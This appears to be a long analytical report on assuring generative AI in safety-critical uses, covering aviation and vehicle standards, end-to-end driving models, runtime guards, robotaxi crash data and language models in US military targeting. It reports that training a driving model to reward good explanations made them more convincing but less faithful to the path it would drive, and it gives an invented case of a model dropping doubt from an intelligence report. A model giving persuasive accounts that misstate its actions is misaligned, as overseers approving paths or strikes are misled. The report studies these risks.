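Engineers also analyse how parts can fail. They might ask what happens if a sensor wrongly reports that the wheels are on the ground, or work backwards from a thrust reverser opening in flight to every combination of faults that could cause it. If one broken sensor could cause it alone, they add a second sensor.

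None of this guarantees that the requirements are right. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed in Warsaw in a crosswind, touching down on one side first. Its software waited for weight on both main landing gear legs before allowing the thrust reversers to open, and the delay in braking contributed to the aircraft running off the end of the runway. Two people died, although the software had worked as specified. Investigators could still identify the condition that had caused the delay, and engineers could change it and test the change.

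### Which evidence a generative model lacks

The same methods don't work on a design that a machine has learned from data. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on aviation by the American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that humans cannot directly understand a learned model's complex design or trace its details to what the system is supposed to do. For example, a developer can require the model to recognise articulated buses, but cannot point to the weights that fulfil that requirement.

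Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests run, is easy to achieve for a neural network but gives almost no evidence that the network is safe. The program that runs the network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a test with one photograph can run almost all of its code. How the network labels trucks depends on its weights, which structural coverage does not measure.

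Failure analysis only partly works for generative models. Engineers can assume that a model will sometimes give the worst possible output and design the rest of the system to survive it. But unlike with a sensor that sticks or a wire that breaks, they can't list the circumstances in which the model will fail.

Classifiers have these problems too, but they are worse in large generative models. The developer of a classifier that finds runways in camera images can collect images for the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. A general language model is trained on huge amounts of text for no particular task, and a manufacturer that buys the model may never see that text. Khlaaf and West point out that training a model for general tasks also gives it more ways to fail.

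*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) sets two minimum conditions for safety-critical use: a model must be accurate for its intended purpose, and it must be deterministic. Developers can largely achieve determinism. They can also measure accuracy on test cases, but without other kinds of evidence, those results only weakly support claims about rare situations.

### What the standards accept

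Standards bodies have known about this gap for years. In 2021, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. The response since then has differed between industries, and most older standards do not mention generative models.

IEC 61508 comes closest to expressly excluding AI. A table of software techniques in its 2010 edition marks the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from safety integrity level 2 upwards. This entry covers only one use of AI and predates today's generative models, and a developer may depart from it with a good justification. The standard's other requirements are a bigger obstacle because they depend on a design that people can inspect.

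ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, was last fully revised in 2018. It grades a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The standard covers malfunctions, such as a computer crash, but not errors by a system that is working as designed, such as a camera system that mistakes a white truck for the sky.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses that gap for AI in road vehicles. It calls for a reasoned argument from the developer that the AI is safe enough, supported by evidence about training data, testing and performance after release. It does not rule out generative models as a class, so a carmaker could in principle make the argument for one, but it would be difficult to find evidence that would convince an assessor.

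Aviation standards bodies are writing a new standard for AI, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A draft presented in August 2025 covered only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also went no higher than software level C, so developers could not use it for software whose failure might kill someone. Large language models are outside the draft's scope because they first learn from unlabelled text. A small generative model trained only on recorded flights might be a borderline case.

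The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

EASA is separately preparing binding rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that the proposal is limited to supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA plans to add generative AI later. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet answered the public comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal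 will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The agency's non-binding guidance has gone further. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, reports that the draft would allow ready-made language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. Developers would have to declare the conditions in which a system may operate and show that it performs well within them, instead of tracing each behaviour to a requirement. That is feasible for software that finds runways in daylight, but much harder for a model that accepts any sentence a pilot might say.

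| Standard or proposal | How it keeps generative models out |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Mostly in effect, by requiring a design people can inspect; advises against one use of AI |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | In effect; makes no special provision for them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | At most in effect, if the developer lacks convincing evidence |
| DO-178C (2011) | In effect, especially at the higher levels |
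| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | By scope: labelled examples only, and nothing above level C |
| EASA's proposed rules (2025) | By scope, with an extension planned |
| EASA's draft guidance (2026) | Reportedly admits language models in less critical functions |

These civilian documents apply to a weapon only if a military authority adopts them. The US Department of Defense has its own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which also defines levels of acceptable risk.

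Generative models can also affect safety without being on the aircraft, when engineers use them to prepare the safety evidence. EASA's September paper suggests that an AI tool may need no approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but should need it if a safety-related task relies on unchecked output. Alexander worries that if a model writes the list of hazards, engineers could learn less about the system, even if the list is good. That learning is the main benefit of writing the list, and nobody can judge from the finished list how well the engineers understand the system.

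### Are AI companies lowering the thresholds?

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI companies are replacing established safety limits with weaker ones of their own. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. He proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. He thought experts should calculate the risks, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

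According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies now do both. Their main example is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument that a particular system meets a limit set beforehand for a particular use. They criticise Google DeepMind for a framework in which the safety case helps set the limit. Other companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a number. Khlaaf and West also object to using general benchmarks as evidence of military fitness, since aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general.

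The criticism of benchmarks is convincing, because a high score in mathematics is no evidence that a model can correctly translate an intercepted phone call in Arabic. The evidence that companies have lowered a threshold is weaker. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that no accepted risk threshold for AI exists yet, and the frameworks they criticise mostly concern misuse and loss of control, for which conventional engineering had no numerical threshold either. They warn that a military buyer may mistake a document called a "safety case" for a traditional one and approve a targeting system on that basis.

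Regulators are also reconsidering how much evidence to demand. EASA wrote in its September paper that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Yet according to the blog post, its draft guidance would let developers use an assurance level one step lower if a system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The two positions are compatible in principle, because an assurance level sets how much evidence a developer must provide, not how many accidents are tolerable. But with less evidence, an assessor has less reason to believe that the system meets the safety target.

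### The comparison with human operators

An obvious objection to all these standards is that people do not meet them. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the rate aviation standards allow for a single catastrophic failure. If self-driving cars had driven every mile in the United States in 2013 at half the human death rate, they would have saved about 16,000 lives. A regulator that kept such cars off the road until they reached one failure per billion hours would be responsible for many deaths.

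Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold, partly because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That alone does not justify choosing a human driver who is more dangerous than the AI. A better reason to reject the threshold is that a manufacturer copies the same model into every vehicle, so they can all fail at once. Suppose 10,000 vehicles each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten vehicles will fail each day, and almost never more than 25. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, no vehicle will fail on most days, but all 10,000 will fail together about once every three years.

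The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and so is the risk to any one passenger. But Starr also distinguished this individual risk from societal risk, the risk of single events that kill many people. Emergency services can deal with ten crashes in a day but not with 10,000. Carchidi describes a mild example from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, apparently too many for the company's remote staff to handle, and Waymo suspended its service for the day.

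Using the same software in every vehicle also has an advantage, because one correction can fix the whole fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn from the beginning. People can fail together too, as when a whole unit acts on the same false report. Shared errors are therefore a better reason to set a separate limit on failures across a fleet, and to introduce new versions slowly, than to ignore average human performance.

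A safety test based on averages can mislead. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns against comparing machines in easy conditions with people in all conditions, and against relying on net crash rates that hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. A car that halved total deaths but killed more cyclists would pass such a test. Kalra and Paddock's baseline also includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate, so a comparison with car drivers alone would be stricter.

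Military targeting has no public human error rate comparable to the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human driving. An army would have to record how often its officers misidentify targets before it could show that a model identifies them more reliably. That means investigating strikes that everyone believed had gone well.

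## Generative models in cars, aircraft and drones

Driving is the best-documented case of machines doing a dangerous job alongside people. American companies have to report crashes involving their self-driving cars, and the police record many of the crashes that human drivers cause. Generative models already do some of the processing that turns these cars' sensor data into steering.

### From sensors to steering

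Traditional self-driving software works in four stages. Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, accelerator and brake commands. If a cyclist is approaching a parked van, perception should list both, prediction should estimate that the cyclist will swing out around the van, planning should choose a lower speed, and control should apply the brakes.

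The lists and estimates that pass between the stages make errors easier to trace. After a crash, engineers can check whether the cyclist was on the list and, if so, where the software predicted the cyclist would ride. But each stage passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the list has no entry for a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, the planner cannot use that clue.

An end-to-end system replaces most of these stages with one neural network, which learns largely from recordings of human driving. The network takes in camera images and outputs a path or a steering command. It can learn to use the glance, but engineers have no list to check afterwards. The network is a generative model if it has learned which paths are likely and produces one or more of them. A network that computes a single steering angle for each image is an ordinary trained controller. Company announcements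 often leave unclear which kind they mean.

### How a vision-language-action model drives

A vision-language-action model also takes in images and produces a path, but it can write text in between. The American chip company NVIDIA described one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the tests, the model received images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's recent movements. Software cuts each image into patches and converts them into tokens, turning a 448-by-280-pixel image into 160 tokens. The model then writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and generates a path for about the next six seconds.

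The path consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is how sharply the car turns. Slightly simplified, the software updates the speed v and the heading θ after each time step Δt like this:

v_new = v + a Δt

θ_new = θ + κ v Δt

If a car at 20 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² with a curvature of 0.01 per metre, after a tenth of a second it is moving at 19.7 m/s and has turned 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. Working with acceleration and curvature keeps the path smooth enough for a real car to follow, but the path can still be unsafe, for example if it leads into a wall.

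A separate part of the model generates the numbers by starting with random values and refining them into a plausible path in five steps. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 for the explanation. Writing the path token by token, as a chatbot writes text, would bring the total to 312 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels about 2 metres in 99 milliseconds and about 6 metres in 312 milliseconds.

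The explanation can be a hallucination. An early version of the model described a construction site as ordinary driving and did not mention the barriers. The explanation can also be sensible but not match the path. NVIDIA's researchers tried to correct both faults with further training that used rewards. Another AI model graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and a program checked whether they matched the path.

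| What the further training rewarded | Grade of explanations | Explanations matching the path | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Good explanations that match the path | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| The same, plus safe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations made them more convincing but less faithful to what the car would do. In the last version, about one explanation in six still did not match. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the program also counted as mismatches any explanations it could not interpret. A person using these explanations to sign off on a path could still read "stopping for pedestrians" and approve one that does not stop.

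The researchers also tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version that wrote no explanations. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model has also driven a test car through city traffic without human intervention, but a successful demonstration provides little evidence about rare failures.

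### Who uses generative models on the road

Simulation is the least controversial use. In February, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates artificial camera and lidar images. It can continue a recorded drive with events that never happened, such as a car coming the wrong way. These images don't steer real cars, but driving software trained on them may learn behaviour that works only in simulation. If simulated pedestrians always step back from the kerb, a car might learn not to slow down for them. Waabi, a rival developer, measures how similarly its software drives in simulation and on the road, and claims a score of 99.7%. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi's chief executive thinks developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it.

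Waymo also uses a generative model to advise its driving software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lane is physically clear. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and explains that such models are too slow for real-time control and judge space too poorly to drive on their own.

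Waymo's 2025 post describes a "generative ML model" that produces the car's paths and a separate layer of software that checks them. Cummings wrote in her paper on weapons that self-driving cars did not contain generative AI, "at least for now". By Waymo's own description, that is no longer true of its robotaxis. Unlike a chatbot, the model uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Waymo trains it on driving.

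Waymo objects to leaving all of the driving to one network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

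NVIDIA's statements about whether Alpamayo runs in cars seem to conflict. In January 2026, the company announced that Alpamayo models would not run directly in vehicles but would serve as "teachers", large models whose behaviour developers transfer to smaller ones. On the product page for its driving software, DRIVE AV, NVIDIA says that Alpamayo "is deployed" in the part it describes as driving end to end. Both statements can be true if the cars carry a smaller version. NVIDIA describes such an arrangement for the later Alpamayo 2 Super, with the large model in the cloud and specialised ones in the vehicle. The large model has 34 billion parameters (weights), and NVIDIA says it can also label training data.

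The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use NVIDIA's DRIVE AV. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the main driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. The system is level 2, so the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they drive without supervision under certain conditions.

Tesla uses a single end-to-end neural network, with cameras as its only sensors. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, drive without a safety driver. KOCPC, a technology blog, reports that Tesla tests its software in a neural-network simulator, and that version 14 of its Full Self-Driving software includes small versions of models that explain a scene in words. Wayve, a British company, also builds its system around one large network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in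 Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that generative models of the world help the system reason about complex situations. The Chinese carmakers Li Auto and XPeng announced vision-language-action models for their driver-assistance systems in 2025.

### Aircraft and drones

Airliners are the furthest from using generative models in flight, because assessors accept almost no learned software in critical functions. Experimental aircraft have fewer restrictions. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, with safety pilots on board. The agents were controllers trained by trial and error in simulation, not generative models.

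Developers of drones are more willing to let a generative model choose the route. Scout AI's Fury chooses it while conventional code keeps each drone stable. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi (2024) write in *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* that this is attractive because a language model has general knowledge about where things usually are, so a robot looking for a book can start near the bookshelves. A drone looking for trucks could likewise follow the roads first. However, Jabbour and Janapa Reddi warn that these models lack formal guarantees, may be too slow, and can lose old skills when developers train them for new ones.

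### A runtime guard, step by step

Engineers can use a generative model without trusting it if a simpler system prevents its worst errors. F-16 fighters have had a similar system since 2014, although it protects against pilots' errors rather than a model's. It continually calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and pulls up if the pilot does not. It works whether the pilot has fainted or is distracted, and it has saved more than ten pilots.

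A runtime guard applies the same idea to software. The complex model proposes a path, and the guard checks it against a fixed rule before the car follows it. If the path breaks the rule, the guard replaces it with something safer, usually braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017, gives a guard exact limits to enforce, such as the minimum distance to the car in front.

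The rule assumes the worst that can reasonably happen. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes less hard. The minimum distance d is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b₁ and b₂ are how hard the rear and front cars brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

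Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car takes half a second to respond. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The rear car must therefore stay at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres behind.

If the gap is 50 metres, the guard accepts the proposed path. If it is 40 metres, the guard rejects any path that does not include braking, and brakes the car at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is large enough again. This check does not depend on how the model produced the path, so an assessor can check one short formula instead of every path the model might generate.

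The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the rear car could also brake at 8 m/s², a gap of about 14 metres would be enough. If a wet road limited it to 3 m/s² while the front car could still brake at 8, the gap would need to be about 62 metres, and a guard set to 43 metres would allow a crash. Developers cannot simply choose the most cautious numbers, because other drivers tend to move into large gaps.

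Waymo's checking layer is only partly a guard of this simple kind. Waymo says the layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, but is based on AI and uses reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". This may let it recognise dangers that no formula covers. It also makes the layer harder to verify, and some situations may cause errors in both the layer and the model it checks. NVIDIA's parallel safety system is closer to the traditional idea because it is conventional software with its own perception.

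### What a guard cannot catch

A guard that measures distances relies on perception to detect the objects around the vehicle. If perception misses a stopped truck, the guard treats the road as empty and approves a path into the truck. In the Cruise car that ran into the articulated bus, a guard using the same list of objects would have measured the distance to the front half of the bus. Giving the guard its own perception system would help, unless low sun or fog caused errors in both systems.

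False objects cause the opposite problem. If the perception system reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow, the guard will make the car brake, and the car behind may not stop in time. A guard can also approve a path that keeps a safe distance from everything but takes the car into a flooded street or against a police officer's hand signals.

Even the emergency manoeuvre can be dangerous. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings describes how the robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, and she fell underneath. It then drove to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds before the impact, but the robotaxi had sped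 up and had not sounded its horn.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the car dragged the woman because its software mistook the crash for a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here it caused further injuries. Cummings's explanation, that the software "forgot" the woman because computer vision has no memory, is too general, since driving software can keep track of objects that disappear from view. A distance rule would not have stopped the car, because it had no sensors underneath and no longer detected anyone in its way.

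### What crash data show about three weaknesses

The Cruise crash is one of many that Cummings uses to warn about AI in weapons. In her paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, she sorts the 2023 crashes of self-driving cars in California into four categories. In half of them, the self-driving car may have braked for something that was not there, known as phantom braking, and another car hit it from behind. In 33%, the self-driving car responded badly to someone else's unexpected action. Missed objects accounted for 10% and poor plans for 7%.

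Cummings considers the 50% alarming because only about 30% of human crashes involve being hit from behind. But these percentages do not show how often crashes happen. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared crashes per mile. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas, and that other cars rear-ended them 40% less often.

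Both findings can be true. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. A fleet with 68% fewer crashes in total and 40% fewer hits from behind has 32 crashes, 18 of them from behind. That is 56% of its crashes, even though it is hit from behind less often than human drivers are. A high share of rear-end crashes is therefore poor evidence that phantom braking makes robotaxis more dangerous than people. Phantom braking is still a fault, and American regulators have investigated it in Teslas after several deaths.

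The table compares Cummings's shares with the most relevant rates for Waymo. The two columns are only roughly comparable because her figures include other companies and a missed object can lead to several kinds of crash.

| Weakness | Share of self-driving car crashes in California, 2023 (Cummings) | Waymo's rate per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 10% | 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle (IIHS) |
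| Phantom braking | 50%, possibly | 40% fewer crashes in which another car rear-ends it (Teoh and colleagues) |
| Poor response to unexpected actions | 33% | 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, 86% fewer that injure cyclists (Waymo) |

### How far to trust the crash rates

The IIHS comparison is the most independent, but it rests on few crashes. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver from 2021 to 2024 and had 64 crashes that counted, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. To decide which crashes to count, the researchers read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers could calculate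 rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers in a traffic-safety journal, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmarks. Insurance claims give similar results and do not depend on anyone's judgement of a written description. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern safety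 aids.

By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. On its safety page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. That distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo updated its software many times while covering it.

Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to cause injuries partly because many of the cars carry no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Among crashes above a certain severity, 66% of those with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference.

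Jang also found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another car hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Sudden braking could exaggerate this contrast by causing more cars to hit driverless cars from behind. Jang sees no sign of that, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This evidence is weak, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when another car hits it.

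The study also shows how a generative model can introduce errors into safety evidence. Jang had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the companies' crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording, which influenced the model even though it was instructed to use only the point of contact. Jang therefore used the recorded data to count who hit whom.

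We can infer little about other systems from Waymo's results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, a free driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Tesla's figures, discussed in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), suggest that its cars travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its software switched on, compared with 0.7 million for American drivers. But a person was supervising the software, and the comparison is with average drivers rather than people driving similar cars.

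### What the evidence says about generative models

These crash rates measure entire systems, which include lidar, detailed maps, checking software and remote staff as well as any generative model. The IIHS data end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its path-generating model, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of those miles such a model drove. The more recent miles are good evidence that a car containing a generative model can be much safer than a human driver, but not that the model would be safe alone, and Waymo says it would not be.

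Cummings's data have the same limitation. She calls false detections "hallucinations", but most of her examples concern recognition software. They show that learned systems fail in ways their designers did not expect. This is a reason for caution about generative models, but it does not show whether they are worse. Autoware mostly follows the traditional design in separate stages, yet it still performed badly.

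A more direct test would compare the same car with and without its generative model. *Alpamayo-R1* comes closest, comparing two versions in simulated scenes, but both are generative. Companies could also publish how often their guards reject a generated path, and how often the rejected path would have led to a crash, to show how many of the model's errors the rest of the system has to catch.

In the Geneva paper, Cummings concludes that governments should prefer strict governance and testing of AI weapons to outright bans. She argues that a ban would be impractical because the same technology is used in home devices and in software that plans airliner routes. The moratorium she proposed in 2025 was stricter, but it covered only generative AI, which she still considers highly unsuitable for weapons. She again calls for physical test ranges, and wants countries to agree on specific test procedures.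 Waymo goes further, maintaining that nothing can replace driving without a person in the car. Robotaxis gained that experience over millions of ordinary trips, and most of their mistakes damaged only vehicles. Armed drones have no equivalent of an ordinary trip, and Cummings does not say how many failures on a test range would be too many.

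## Language models in military targeting

The best-documented military use of generative models is at headquarters, not aboard drones. Language models there read reports, suggest targets and help draft plans, while officers formally decide what to attack. Outsiders know much less about how well this works than about how well robotaxis work. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticises the "minimal transparency" around the military's growing use of AI.

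### How an error travels from a report to a strike

Armies divide targeting in different ways, but they generally have to find a possible target, identify it, check the attack against the law, choose a weapon, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page US manual on target development alone. The manual includes a warning, in bold type, that carelessness can have "negative strategic repercussions".

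An invented case shows how one error could pass through every step. An informant tells an army that, according to neighbours, there may be rockets in a warehouse. The intelligence staff use a language model to translate, search and summarise thousands of such reports, along with intercepted calls and satellite images. The model leaves out the doubt and writes that the warehouse contains rockets. An analyst who opened the original report would notice the error within a minute, but the staff use the model so that they don't have to open most reports.

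Next, the staff must identify the building and find out who uses it. The model can collect everything the army has on the address and draft a target file. It repeats the claim about the rockets and adds a description from a database entry that is four years old. Since then, an aid organisation has rented half the building. The file now contains the model's error about the rockets and an outdated description that the model copied correctly from the database.

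The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives (distinction). It prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A language model can find the relevant rules and draft an assessment. Because the file records rockets but no aid workers, the draft describes an attack on the warehouse as lawful. A lawyer who checks only the legal reasoning will find no error.

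Specialised software usually calculates what a warhead will do to a building, but a language model can gather the inputs and compare the options. If the building is wrongly believed to hold rockets, a large warhead seems appropriate and nobody sees a reason to choose a smaller one or wait until the building is empty, so the error affects how many people will die.

The commander then receives a summary, a legal assessment and a weapon recommendation. All three depend on one informant's remark about what the neighbours think, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the remark, although it appears to. Once the commander approves the strike, a language model can contribute little to carrying it out. Somebody watching live video might still see the aid workers and call off the attack.

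After the strike, a model can draft the damage report from images and intercepted calls. Burning rockets would probably have caused further explosions, so a lack of explosions should raise doubts that rockets were there. If the model copies the target file's wording instead of using this evidence, it will report a destroyed rocket store. The army's database then records a confirmed success, and the informant seems more credible next time. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes this danger as a decision loop that becomes self-referential and reinforces its own assumptions.

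### What is known about Maven, Claude and Grok

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, and it uses data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Maven also handles maps, sensor data and the flow of work between offices, and as a whole it is not a generative model.

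Officials have confirmed that the system is in wide use. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already uses it, and cites a memo in which the deputy defense secretary promised it stable funding. During the first week of the war against Iran, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said it was using AI tools to manage enormous amounts of data. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces had by then hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

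The most specific official statement comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a sworn statement about Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's xAI. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes him saying that Grok is part of Maven and supports missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

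Several headlines credited Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in Iran, but the sentence they relied on, quoted in Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, is about Maven, which originally ran on Claude. Stanley did call the strikes "a testament" to the efficiency Grok made possible, but did not explain how anyone had used Grok. The government also had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance, because it was asking the court to dismiss a case against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres.

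Stanley added that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, which he equated to 1.5 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would read 120,000 words, so reading one day's text would take 12,500 people. Only part of this text concerns targets, but nobody can check a model's work at that scale by reading everything it has processed.

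Press reports based on unnamed sources go further than the official statements. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several people familiar with US operations who say that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets in Iran for commanders. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an estimate by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The estimate covers targets processed, not attacked, and does not show how many were correct.

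AI has moved into targeting faster than some insiders expected. In February 2024, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, predicted that it would be five years before the US military felt comfortable letting AI recommend weapons or the order of attacks (Manson, 2024, *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, Is Just The Beginning*). Two years later, senior US officials said that Maven had identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped to choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Developers are also building a tool from AI agents that would offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

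The Pentagon maintains that people make the decisions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas. This is compatible with the press reports, since a model can propose a target that an officer then approves. Hegseth's statement leaves open how closely the officer reviews the proposal.

Press reports say that US forces used Claude in the operation that removed Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro from power in January 2026. Claude's role is not publicly known, so the reports are evidence that the military uses Claude in operations, but not that Claude chose targets in this one.

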